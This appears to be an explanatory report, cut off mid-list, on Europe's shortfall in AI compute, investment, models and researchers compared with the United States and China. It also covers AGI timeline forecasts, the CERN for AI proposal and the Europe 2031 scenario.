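# Europe's compute and funding gap if artificial general intelligence is built abroad

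## The question, the terms and the role of compute

Europe's compute and funding gap is how much less computing power and investment European AI developers have than those in the United States and China. The gap matters most if AI keeps improving until it can do most of the cognitive work that people are now paid to do. A few American and Chinese companies are closest to that point. The question is what Europe would lose if one of them got there first, and whether Europe could have built such a system itself.

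Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, answered the first half of that question on 30 November 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*, she told reporters in Brussels that reliance on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others". Many Europeans disagree, either because they doubt such systems are coming or because they would rather spend the money on using AI than on building it. "Europe" here means the European Union, except where a figure is described as also including the UK, Switzerland or Norway.

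### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, according to the working definition that Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) use in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a study that RAND Europe, a policy research institute, published with the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which arguably includes physical labour. Some researchers informally use the term for a much earlier stage, when AI does AI research better than people do. Negele and colleagues suggest that AI might progress in stages, from AI research to science generally, then to all cognitive work, and finally to physical work too. Years could separate the first stage from the last, which helps to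 explain why many chief executives suggest that AGI already exists, as TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* noted, while other people think it is decades away.

Transformative AI means AI whose effects on the economy and on power are comparable to those of the industrial revolution, whether or not it matches humans at every task. A system that could do any office job would be AGI, but it would not be transformative if law and habit kept it out of offices.

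Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains them. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes models still under development as well as those on the market. This wider definition is useful because leading developers use their best models internally before any release, according to expert findings summarised in Agenda Digitale's *Frontier AI in UE, la strada per la sovranità*. Outsiders therefore have an incomplete picture of what the frontier can do, and a developer's lag, meaning how many months it trails the frontier, may be longer than a comparison of public products suggests.

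The distinctions between training and inference, and between open-weight and closed models, also matter for Europe. Training produces a model, and inference is running the finished model, whether to answer a person's question or to let an agent work through a long task on its own. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the trained parameters ("weights") of an open-weight model and run it. A closed model stays on machines that its developer or a cloud company controls, and customers can use it over the internet only as long as the supplier lets them.

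### How money becomes capability

Compute is the processing power that training and inference use. Engineers measure it in chips, arithmetic operations, or the electrical power of the data centres that house the chips.

The chain starts with capital. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect to make about $760 billion of capital investments in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), though not all of that is for AI. The money for AI buys specialised chips, buildings to house them and electricity, which is often the hardest of the three to get. OpenAI and Meta have each announced a site of 5 gigawatts (GW), or 5,000 megawatts. Negele and colleagues cite a projection that the world's AI data centres will need 68 GW by 2027, slightly more than Poland's total generating capacity. A company that goes from 1,000 chips to 10,000 may only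 have to buy servers, but going from 100,000 to a million may mean building power stations. That second range begins at the minimum size of an "AI gigafactory", the EU's name for a publicly supported data centre with at least 100,000 advanced chips.

Developers then spend the compute in three ways. The first is training. A model initially learns to imitate a vast body of text and other data. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, it makes many attempts at a problem, a checking program or a second model grades them, and the training strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. The second is research. Developers test new methods by running experiments, and some improvements show up only at very large scale, so a laboratory with few chips may be unable to find them or even to confirm that a rival's idea works. The third is inference, which means running the trained model to serve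 customers. Spending more computation on a question also improves the model's answers, up to a point where the returns diminish. Downloading a model for free therefore does not give a user the same capability as the company that trained it, because someone still has to pay for the machines that run it.

Customers bring revenue, which reassures investors, and researchers tend to move to where the salaries and chips are. All of this helps fund the next, larger data centre. But if businesses adopt AI more slowly than investors hope, funding could quickly run out and break this cycle. TechRadar described fears of an AI bubble around the stock market flotation of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

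A developer that stops adding compute soon falls behind, even if it keeps up with new methods. Negele and colleagues report that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. Suppose two developers start level, and one follows both trends while the other adopts every new method immediately but adds no chips. After two years, the first trains with 5 × 5 = 25 times as much compute as at the start, and better methods make that compute 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as effective, so its "effective compute" has risen 200-fold. The second developer's has risen only 8-fold. It would need roughly three more years of better methods to reach 200, and by then the first would be far ahead again.

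The example favours the second developer in one respect, because companies do not share their methods with rivals. But it overstates what the gap means for users. Performance rises much less than proportionally with effective compute, so 25 times the compute does not make a product 25 times as good. The fivefold growth also cannot continue forever. Negele and colleagues think a slowdown in the coming years is plausible, though they see no decisive barrier in compute before AGI.

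### How near AGI may be

Negele and colleagues concluded in December 2025 that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They first collected other people's forecasts, which disagree widely but have shifted towards earlier dates. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for a demanding version of AGI was about 50 years away in 2020, but by late 2024 forecasters there gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2031. Statistical models tend to give later dates, and one weighted average of such models, from 2023, had its median in the 2080s. Negele and colleagues then looked for a bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms that would rule out an early date, and found none. They claim only that near-term AGI is plausible enough that European governments should plan for it.

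Their reading stopped in November 2025, and they described systems that won gold medals in mathematics competitions for school pupils but could not reliably run a small vending-machine business. In September 2026 OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. That November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #196*. Claude also writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic's engineers add to their products.

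Some forecasters have responded by bringing their dates forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that an AI able to replace a leading company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it did in the past, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration comes from AI itself.

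The forecast relies heavily on one estimate, and METR would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The forecasters' own record is also a reason for caution, because in August the core of the same group, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed. Mowshowitz, who takes the evidence seriously, puts the chance of the automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

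The sceptics accept that AI is improving fast but doubt that this will lead to runaway acceleration. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the loop by which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than current data suggest before it could sustain itself. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan predicts no sudden break because he expects that, even if AI could do every task people know how to specify, the work between those tasks, which is hard to write down, would still need humans. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, partly shares the sceptics' doubts. He expects superintelligence by 2030 but thinks it "totally wrong" that today's models could automate all white-collar work, because they lack basic abilities to learn on the job.

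The forecasts have also become politically contested in Europe. Von der Leyen said in 2025 that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026, and more than 200 scientists and scholars signed a letter asking her to retract such claims. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) calls them speculation borrowed from technology executives. When a critic asked for the Commission's evidence, officials pointed to essays and books by those executives, according to EUobserver's *Von der Leyen caught in AI hype trap*. The complaint about sourcing was fair, but the forecast looks much less foolish after the mathematics of autumn 2026.

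The date AGI arrives affects which responses are possible for Europe. ABC Color's *Von der Leyen recibe una hoja de ruta para impulsar la IA* (2026) reported that the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI has proposed raising Europe's share of the world's AI compute to 15 per cent by 2030. That capacity would be ready in time to matter if AGI comes in 2035, but if it comes in 2027, Europe will have roughly the data centres and suppliers it has now.

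### Dependence or marginalisation

The study by Negele and colleagues is a narrative literature review, so the researchers chose and weighed the material by judgement rather than by a fixed statistical procedure. They read about 300 English-language works between July and November 2025. They then assessed how well Europe's governments understand frontier AI, how strong its position and bargaining power are, and how robust its policies are, and judged Europe inadequate on all three. This kind of review can assemble an argument better than it can test one, since much of the material consists of forecasts and scenarios.

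They argue that, on its present course, Europe may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI systems and relative economic and strategic marginalisation. If European firms and ministries rely on foreign AGI, they share in the growth, but the supplier or its government decides who gets access and on what terms. If Europe avoids foreign AGI to protect its independence, it grows more slowly than the countries that use it and may also lose military power.

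The choice between dependence and marginalisation rests on disputable assumptions. Dependence is dangerous only if suppliers might really withhold or degrade the service, and marginalisation is serious only if AGI makes a large difference to growth and power. Europe avoids the choice if it can build a competitive system of its own.

Negele and colleagues did not try to settle these points. They recommended that the Commission President order an "AGI Preparedness Report", modelled on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank. An independent lead author with political standing and technical credibility would deliver it, ideally within six months, and present it to the EU's heads of government. It would cover how Europe can gain from AGI and remain sovereign, how its institutions and societies should prepare,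 and how it can help keep the world stable. The argument for studying these questions before spending is that hundreds of billions of euros put into data centres could be wasted if the technology changes direction, and that Europe may get only a few attempts. The obvious objection is that reports are easy to shelve. Negele and colleagues themselves note that a year after Draghi's report appeared, EU institutions and governments had fully carried out 43 of its 383 recommendations.

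As of early December 2026, the Commission has not publicly commissioned such a report. It has taken two steps in that direction, but neither produced a plan for the arrival of AGI. In April its AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, convened more than 100 experts on frontier AI, and in July it published their findings. The experts warned that the next one to two years could be decisive, but the document does not state the Commission's official position, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026). On 30 November the special envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, presented his blueprint. It came months early because AI was moving so fast, and it deals mostly with getting AI into hospitals, factories and farms, according to IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch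 up in AI* (2026). The blueprint is also only advisory, and a public consultation is open until 22 January 2027, as Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China* reported.

In the absence of an official plan, five positions compete:

1. Europe should build a frontier developer of its own, because only an owner can be sure of keeping the technology.
2. Europe should pay for research into new methods, since it is more likely to win with a better idea than by outspending American companies on the current one.
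3. Europe should secure guaranteed access to foreign frontier AI, partly by hosting much more compute on its own soil, as a group including the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager proposed in a strategy that Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026) described.
4. Europe should regulate sensibly and adopt the best AI that anyone sells, the course that Bruegel's *Europe's artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) recommends.
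5. Europe should put safety and international agreement first, because an AGI that nobody can control would endanger Europeans whoever built it.

They disagree about whether Europe could pay for a competitive effort and find the electricity to run it, and whether it can rely on foreign companies and their governments to keep supplying what it needs. They also disagree about how much Europe would lose in growth, defence and security by being some months or years behind.

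## How large Europe's gap is in compute, capital and models

Europe has roughly 5 per cent of the world's AI compute and attracts about the same share of private investment in AI. Both shares are far smaller than its share of the world economy, which the Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), a French think tank, puts at about 16 per cent. In 2025 European developers produced two of the models that researchers count as notable, while American developers produced 59. The gap in people is narrower, since Europe has about as many AI professionals as the United States, though most of the leading researchers work in America. All these figures are rough, and only some include the UK and Norway.

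### Compute

The best-known estimate is that the EU has nearly 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, the United States about 75 per cent and China 14 per cent. Negele and colleagues took these figures from a 2025 dataset by Pilz and colleagues, who listed AI supercomputers and added up how many operations a second each region's machines could perform. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers and overrepresents government machines. This probably overstates Europe's share, because the largest private sites are American.

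Newer estimates are close to this one. In his November blueprint, the special envoy Jim Hagemann Snabe put Europe's share at under 5 per cent. He and his team also expect two American sites, totalling 2.4 GW, to have more AI capacity than all of Europe by the end of 2026, according to Adevărul's *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China*.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future with AI, gives a figure of roughly 5 per cent for Europe, including the UK and Norway. It draws on a search of press releases, news reports and existing datasets for European AI data centres of 10 MW or more, and projects that Europe will have about 2 GW by the end of 2026. Daan Juijn and Michiel Bakker worked on both the forecast and the study by Negele and colleagues, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

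The share at the end of 2026 may be lower than 5 per cent. The same forecasters estimate that the world had about 30 GW of AI capacity at the start of the year and that this is currently growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, capacity would reach about 66 GW by the end of December, and two gigawatts would be 3 per cent of the total.

The lowest estimate of Europe's share comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It assigns 87 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2026 to the United States and 11 per cent to China, which leaves about 2 per cent for everyone else, Europe included. A draft of the Europe 2031 forecast explains that this figure is lower than others because the AI Futures Project treats all Western compute as if it were in the United States. That simplification is tolerable in a forecast about American and Chinese companies, but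 it leaves chips located in Europe out of Europe's share.

Europe's share of compute depends on whether chips are counted by location or by owner. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* (2026) describes a 42 MW data centre in southern Norway whose chips belong to CoreWeave, an American cloud company, and which OpenAI possibly uses. This site counts as European by location but American by ownership, and it does not belong in an EU total because Norway is not a member. The chips at a larger site near Narvik, in the north of the country, will probably belong to Nscale, a British company, but the likely user is Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026). A government has legal power over a data centre on its territory, whoever owns it, but neither site does much to ease a shortage of compute for training Europe's own models.

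The unit of measurement affects China's share of the world's AI compute more than Europe's. China has about 11.5 per cent measured by electrical power, but only about 5 per cent measured by computing speed, because Chinese chips do less computation per watt. Europe and the United States use the same hardware, so Europe 2031 could compare them in gigawatts without distorting the result.

Figures for all European data centres are much larger. The Commission says that EU data centres had about 12 GW of installed capacity in 2025 and expects about 28 GW by 2030, as The National's *Making our own choices* (2026) reported. These totals include data centres that host websites and company databases, and only a small part of the 12 GW runs AI chips.

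### The largest sites

Training a frontier model takes many chips working closely together, so the size of individual sites matters. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates their size from satellite images, building permits and company disclosures. The largest AI data centre it knows of is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, where the computing equipment draws 1,246 MW. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, is second at 1,037 MW.

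Together they draw about 2.3 GW, so they may well be the two sites Snabe's team meant. If Europe has about 2 GW, the team's claim holds, but not by much. The margin also depends on whether the figures include cooling and other overheads, which add 20 to 50 per cent to the computing equipment's power draw.

CoreWeave's site in Narvik, Norway, has about one thirtieth of the power of Colossus 2 in the United States. Narvik should reach 92 MW by the end of 2026, although Epoch AI believed that none of its buildings was running in July. Narvik compares better in computing speed, because its chips will be newer. Epoch measures speed in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a model from 2022, that would do the same work. Narvik should have 265,000 H100-equivalents and Colossus 2 has 1,475,000, so Narvik would have a little under a fifth of the compute with about a fourteenth of the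 power. Europe may have larger sites that Epoch has missed, since its database covered an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Site sizes also give a rough idea of how far Europe lags in infrastructure. By Epoch AI's count, the world's largest site had 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025 and 300,000 that June. If Narvik opens on schedule, it will be about as large as the world's largest site was 18 to 22 months earlier. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

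A small share of the world's compute could still be enough for one serious developer. Silicon Continent, a newsletter about Europe's economy, argued that 4.8 per cent would allow Europe to work close to the frontier if the chips were concentrated in a few places. This is supported by the fact that 2 GW on one site would exceed Colossus 2. But Europe's chips are scattered among many sites and owners, most of whom already have customers. France was the only European country in the top 20 of a list of the world's largest existing and planned data centres that Silicon Continent reviewed. France's biggest project, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, would have ranked eleventh.

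### Capital

Europe received 5 to 6 per cent of the world's private investment in AI in 2025, according to figures from Snabe's blueprint that Adevărul reported. Negele and colleagues cite a similar share for the first half of 2024, when about 6 per cent of the more than $35 billion invested in AI start-ups worldwide went to companies in the EU. Europe's share has therefore hardly changed, while total investment has grown very quickly.

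The amounts are harder to establish than the shares. *AI power play*, a Euronews article by Batista Cabanas and Heinz, puts annual venture investment in AI at $7–8 billion in the EU and $60–70 billion in the United States. *Europe*, a report by the technology investment company Prosus, gives a much higher European figure, $21.8 billion for 2025, which it calls a record. Part of the difference must be that Prosus treats London as a European hub, and the two sources probably also define AI companies differently. Even the higher European figure is well below the US estimate.

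The funding gap opens as companies mature. Prosus found that Europe and the United States each produce about 900 new venture-backed AI companies a year, and that early-stage funding is nearly equal, at $4 billion in Europe and $5 billion in America. At the late stage, American companies received $141 billion, almost twelve times the $12 billion that European companies received. About 4.8 per cent of American AI start-ups that raise seed money, the first outside investment, reach a value of more than $1 billion, compared with 1.5 per cent in Europe.

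This is the stage at which a developer would need to buy tens of thousands of chips. European companies also turn to foreign investors at this stage, and 73 per cent of the lead investors in large European rounds are American. Some companies move their legal home as well. Lovable, a fast-growing AI company in Stockholm with a Swedish founder and Swedish early investors, is incorporated in Delaware because that makes it easier to raise capital in America.

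Prosus concludes that Europe is short of capital but not of talent or ideas. Prosus invests in technology companies, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and the figures do not quite establish it. Investors put very large sums into companies they expect to dominate a market, and a handful of frontier developers account for much of the American total. Europe may have few large rounds partly because it has few such companies. The causes are hard to separate, since a company can rarely become a frontier developer without the money. But European funds also allocate the money they have differently, putting 12 per cent of their capital into AI, compared with 76 per cent for American funds.

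A single American deal can now raise more money than European AI companies raise in several years. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it sold about $81 billion of shares, the Associated Press reported. That is nearly four times the total Prosus counted for all European AI companies in 2025, and more than the roughly $50 billion of private AI investment that Batista Cabanas and Heinz report for all EU countries over the past decade. The comparison exaggerates the difference in a typical year, because a stock market flotation is not venture funding and this one was the largest on record. It still gives a fair idea of what a European developer would be bidding against for chips and staff.

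Most of the money for data centres comes from the big cloud companies' own budgets and borrowing, which the venture figures exclude. JLL, a property consultancy, estimates that the four largest will spend $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, as Euronext reported. Some of this pays for sites in Europe, but no European company spends nearly as much.

### Models

The blueprint counts 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and two from Europe, including the UK. Negele and colleagues put the 2024 figures at 40, 15 and three. They left Google DeepMind out of the European total because, although based in London, it belongs to an American company. Europe's fall from three to two means little by itself, but the US count rose by 19 and China's by 20.

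Epoch AI calls a model notable if it improves on the best result in a recognised test, gathers more than 1,000 citations, has historical importance or sees significant use. The number of notable models therefore measures how much important research a region produces, and is a poor guide to who has the best model. A region could have a single model on the list and still lead the world, so it takes test scores to show that Europe does not.

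In 2025 the most advanced model from Mistral, a French company and Europe's best-known AI developer, scored 75.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 scored 85.1 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 88 per cent. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis estimated from tests like this one that Mistral trailed the best American and Chinese models by 6 to 12 months. Industry analysts estimated that China trailed the United States by 3 to 6 months. Mistral's model also cost more to use than DeepSeek's.

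There seems to be no comparable estimate for late 2026, and a figure from 2025 is old in this field. Even if Europe still trails by 6 to 12 months, the capability gap has probably grown, because AI now improves more each month. METR estimates that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as in the past. At that rate, a lag of 6 to 12 months today would equal one of 12 to 24 months at the old pace.

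A lag of months can make an enormous commercial difference. Negele and colleagues compare OpenAI, whose annualised revenue had reached $10 billion by June 2025, with Mistral, which expected $60 million for that year. They infer that the leader earns revenue far out of proportion to its lead. That is plausible, but OpenAI also had an earlier start, a famous product and much more money for marketing, so the lag cannot account for the whole difference.

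Compute does not fully explain the shortage of European models either. Measured by computing speed, China has about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to the newer estimate that Europe 2031 cites. That is close to Europe's share, yet Chinese developers produced 35 notable models. One reason is that Chinese companies own the chips in that estimate, whereas some of the largest European sites serve American customers. Another is that China has more people who can build such models.

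### Researchers and engineers

Most of the world's top AI researchers worked for American organisations in 2022. About 12 per cent worked in China, 8 per cent in continental Europe and 8 per cent in the UK, according to data from the think tank MacroPolo that Negele and colleagues cite. MacroPolo counts people who publish at highly selective conferences such as NeurIPS. This method probably understates the American lead, because frontier companies keep much of their best work secret and so their staff publish less.

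A good part of the American total comes from Europe. Batista Cabanas and Heinz report that three in four Europeans who earn an AI doctorate at an American university stay in the United States for at least five years. That figure covers only people who had already left Europe to study, and researchers who earned their doctorates at home may be much more likely to stay.

Below the top level, the numbers look better for Europe but are inconsistent. Prosus counts about 325,000 AI professionals on each side of the Atlantic, while Batista Cabanas and Heinz write that the EU has about 30 per cent more per head than the United States. Both cannot be right under the same definition, because the EU has about 100 million more inhabitants, so equal totals would mean fewer per head. The two sources probably define AI professionals differently. Negele and colleagues distinguish software and data staff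 who use basic AI methods, of whom the EU has more than enough, from engineers who can develop advanced models, for whom there are fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates per vacancy.

In Europe, 48 per cent of AI professionals work in older industries and 35 per cent in digital companies, compared with 33 and 54 per cent in the United States. Six of Europe's fifteen largest employers of AI staff are big American technology companies, and none of the other nine is a European technology company. An engineer who improves a car factory may do more for Europe's economy than one who trains a chatbot. But a European frontier developer could not treat all 325,000 AI professionals as potential recruits, because only a small fraction of them have ever trained a large model.

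Europe's AI talent is spread thinly. Amsterdam, Berlin and Paris are the only EU cities among the world's 25 largest centres for AI talent, and London ranks eighth. Large American centres such as San Francisco make it easier for people to change employers and learn methods from one another.

### Whether the gap is widening

Europe 2031 gives the most detailed projection, in which the world's total AI capacity reaches 373 GW in 2031, including the 30 GW or so that existed at the start of 2026. It assumes that annual growth will slow from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because chipmakers will not have enough extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. It projects that about 700 of these machines will be in use by then, enough in theory to make chips for 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards. If half of that capacity went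 to AI chips, they could supply 390 to 430 GW, so 373 GW is within reach.

Adding up existing and announced data centres gives a projection of almost 21 GW for Europe in 2031, with 37 per cent of it in France. This projection assumes that most announced projects will go ahead and that European policy will be no more ambitious than it is today. The table shows the expected shares for 2031, converted into gigawatts.

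| Region | Share of world AI compute in 2031 | Approximate capacity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | just under 70% | 255 GW |
| China | about 15% | 56 GW |
| Europe, including the UK and Norway | just above 5% | 21 GW |
| Rest of the world | about 11% | 41 GW |

Europe's share rises to 8 per cent in 2028, when several large projects should have opened, then falls to 5.6 per cent by 2031 even though Europe keeps building. If the world has 175 GW in 2028, a figure chosen for illustration, Europe's 8 per cent would be 14 GW. By 2031 Europe has 21 GW, 50 per cent more, but the world's total has more than doubled to 373 GW.

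AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026) projects that AI capacity in the United States and Europe will each grow about 15-fold by 2031, which would leave the ratio between them roughly unchanged. The absolute gap would still widen fast, reaching about 235 GW in 2031, nearly eight times the AI capacity of the entire world at the start of 2026. A constant ratio may be good enough for serving customers, whose number does not grow 15-fold. The absolute gap matters more for training a frontier model, because Europe would need a site that matches the largest ones elsewhere, and those are growing.

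Europe could easily end up with less than 21 GW. Ten projects account for more than half of the planned capacity, so a few cancellations would change the total considerably. AI World also suspects that the list counts at least one Dutch project twice. The European think tank interface noted that OpenAI paused a British data centre in April 2026 and pulled back from an investment in Norway soon afterwards. But some companies have not yet announced their plans, and the forecasters may have missed existing sites. They think these errors partly cancel out.

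The world total is also uncertain, and targets for Europe go out of date when it changes. In February 2025 the Groupe d'études géopolitiques calculated that Europe would need 20 GW of AI capacity by 2030 to have 16 per cent of the world's compute, matching its share of the world economy. This implied a world total of 125 GW. Sixteen months later, *Europe 2031* projected that Europe would have slightly more than 20 GW by 2031, but barely a third of the share the French group had hoped for. To have 15 per cent, it would now need about 56 GW.

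## The case for building a European frontier developer

Europe has about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, so it will struggle to build the most capable AI itself, though it can buy AI from abroad. Supporters of a European frontier developer think relying on foreign suppliers is a mistake because those suppliers or their governments could withdraw access. A developer that trains its own model and runs it on its own machines can keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government decides.

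Nobody can take back an open-weight model that a user has already downloaded, so it offers some of the security of a European developer for free, but it becomes outdated. According to Mint's *Mistral's €3 billion open AI bet*, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, says that customers want to be sure they will have better models in a year's time, and that Mistral can promise this only if it keeps training its own.

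If Europe owned a frontier developer, it could also influence how the technology is built. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI trustworthy, and that American companies mostly copy one another's approach. Regulators who forbid a dangerous product still need someone else to develop a safer one, and they find it hard to oversee companies whose laboratories are on another continent.

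Juijn and colleagues report that 71 per cent of AI researchers who attended graduate school in Europe still work there, while more than 13 per cent have left for the United States. They think many academics move to private companies because only companies have enough chips to test ideas at scale. A well-equipped European developer would give researchers a reason to stay in Europe. Its revenue would also be taxed and reinvested there.

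The argument from ownership is weaker for future models than for existing ones. A European developer would probably train on chips from Nvidia, an American company, and the US government could restrict those too. But chips that are already installed keep working for about four years. Europe would still be dependent, but in a better position, because losing its chip supply would hurt gradually, while a foreign AI service can stop overnight.

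### A CERN for AI

The most detailed plan for a public developer takes its name from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. Von der Leyen proposed in 2024 that Europe pool its AI resources in a similar way. The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank, then worked out what this would involve in the 2024 report by Juijn and colleagues and in an institutional blueprint in early 2025.

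The 2024 report put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years. The main estimate was €31.5 billion:

| Item | Cost over three years | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips", each with two AI chips | €13 billion | about €65,000 each |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 MW |
| Connections between the chips | €5 billion | a percentage of the price of the chips |
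| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Maintenance and administration | €1 billion | a lump sum |

The energy figure looks too high, since the stated assumptions about power use and price come to about €0.9 billion, but correcting it would hardly change the total. The larger problem is that the estimate is out of date, and matching the frontier today would cost far more. Juijn and colleagues chose 200,000 superchips to match the leading companies' infrastructure by 2026, but Colossus 2 in Memphis alone now draws more than two and a half times as much power as all the sites in their plan.

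However, they wanted Europe to pursue approaches that companies neglect rather than try to beat American companies at their own methods. They proposed 3 to 10 research programmes on these approaches, with enough compute to scale up whatever worked. The institution could still train conventional large models to earn money and gain experience.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposed an institution to pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI and speed up useful applications. At least a quarter of its compute and staff spending would go to foundational research, because managers might otherwise drift towards quick results. Some programmes would follow the model of ARPA, the American defence research agency. In these, a director with a large budget and few constraints would fund outside teams for five to seven years. Permanent in-house teams would train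 the largest models and do work that could have military or criminal uses. The institution would publish the weights of its early models, later license more dangerous models to vetted companies, and keep the most dangerous on its own machines.

Political representatives of the member countries would sit on the governing board and decide strategy, while the director would handle daily management. Two independent expert boards would advise them, one on whether the work still served the mission and the other on scaling up and releasing models. Companies could contribute money and advice but would not control the institution. The founders would include the UK, Switzerland and Canada as well as EU countries. Later members could join on more limited terms, without access to sensitive work.

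For the legal form, the think tank asked The Good Lobby, a non-profit, to compare six existing institutions. It recommended a Joint Undertaking, a separate body that the EU sets up to run research with governments and companies. Article 187 of the TFEU, one of the EU's two main treaties, allows this. Such a body can take public and private money, sell products and set its own salaries. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, is a Joint Undertaking and was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it.

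Europe has no CERN for AI. The Commission backed gigafactories instead. *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe*, from the Centre for Future Generations, still listed a CERN for AI as a long-term goal. In November 2025 France, Germany and the Commission announced a smaller non-profit, the Frontier AI Initiative, but they missed their target of launching it by the end of March 2026. The closest thing to a successor is the European Future AI Initiative, a research laboratory announced in Paris in December 2025.

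### The Europe 2031 scenario

Daan Juijn and Alex Petropoulos, two of the people behind the CERN for AI plan, have since become much less hopeful that Europe can catch up. They and five others wrote *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario published in June 2026. According to *Europe 2031*, the group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors worked mostly in their free time and took no money from the AI industry. They want readers to find the scenario plausible enough to act on, though they do not offer it as a prediction.

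The story follows two fictional characters, a French official at the Commission and a German friend who runs an AI company in San Francisco. The events up to June 2026 are real, but the later events and companies are fictional, including Atlas, the American leader, and Helios, the European champion.

Europe makes the wrong choice in September 2026. The leaders of France and Germany now believe that AI will transform the economy, but their political advisers fear a backlash against drastic measures. They settle for €2 billion for the Frontier AI Initiative, four more gigafactories, and a plan to move critical public services entirely to European cloud and AI software by 2032. Nobody prepares for Helios failing to catch up.

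In 2027 a Chinese open-weight model gives criminals powerful hacking tools. Public bodies that have already switched to European suppliers have the weakest defences and end up paying ransoms. The United States and China then ban the release of frontier weights, which leaves Europe more dependent on closed American models. By January 2028 Helios is about 18 months behind the frontier, the same lag as before, but AI is now improving so fast that 18 months covers many generations of models, compared with one in 2023. France pays €15 billion for 17 per cent of Helios in late 2028, and the gap keeps widening.

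The US government starts rationing AI in April 2029 because compute is scarce. It allows American providers to sell at most a quarter of their frontier inference to a group of about 100 countries that includes most of Europe. European customers alone had been using nearly that much, so their supply roughly halves. The Commission finds that this is economic coercion, but too few governments vote to retaliate. Over the next year, American companies buy up struggling European manufacturers, while unemployment and debt push southern Europe towards a financial crisis.

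In the scenario's main story, Europe's last source of leverage is ASML, a Dutch company and the only one that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. In March 2031 the United States demands control of ASML and threatens to cut off all access to American AI. China threatens to restrict exports if the Dutch agree. The story ends before Europe's leaders decide.

The story cannot show that a European champion would fail, because its writers chose the ending. However, Helios's constant lag becomes more damaging over time, which is consistent with the recent acceleration in AI. Schaefer (2026) notes in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* that two days after the story was published, the US government told Anthropic to block foreigners from its newest model, a kind of restriction the writers had not expected until 2029.

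The writers' demands are surprising for a document that many people read as a call for a European champion. In their summary, Europe 2031 call it unlikely that Europe can still compete in large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. They ask governments to do five other things:

- Bring tens of gigawatts of AI data centres to Europe, partly with American companies, through special zones with fast permits. The data centres would stay under European jurisdiction, and the deals would guarantee access to frontier AI.
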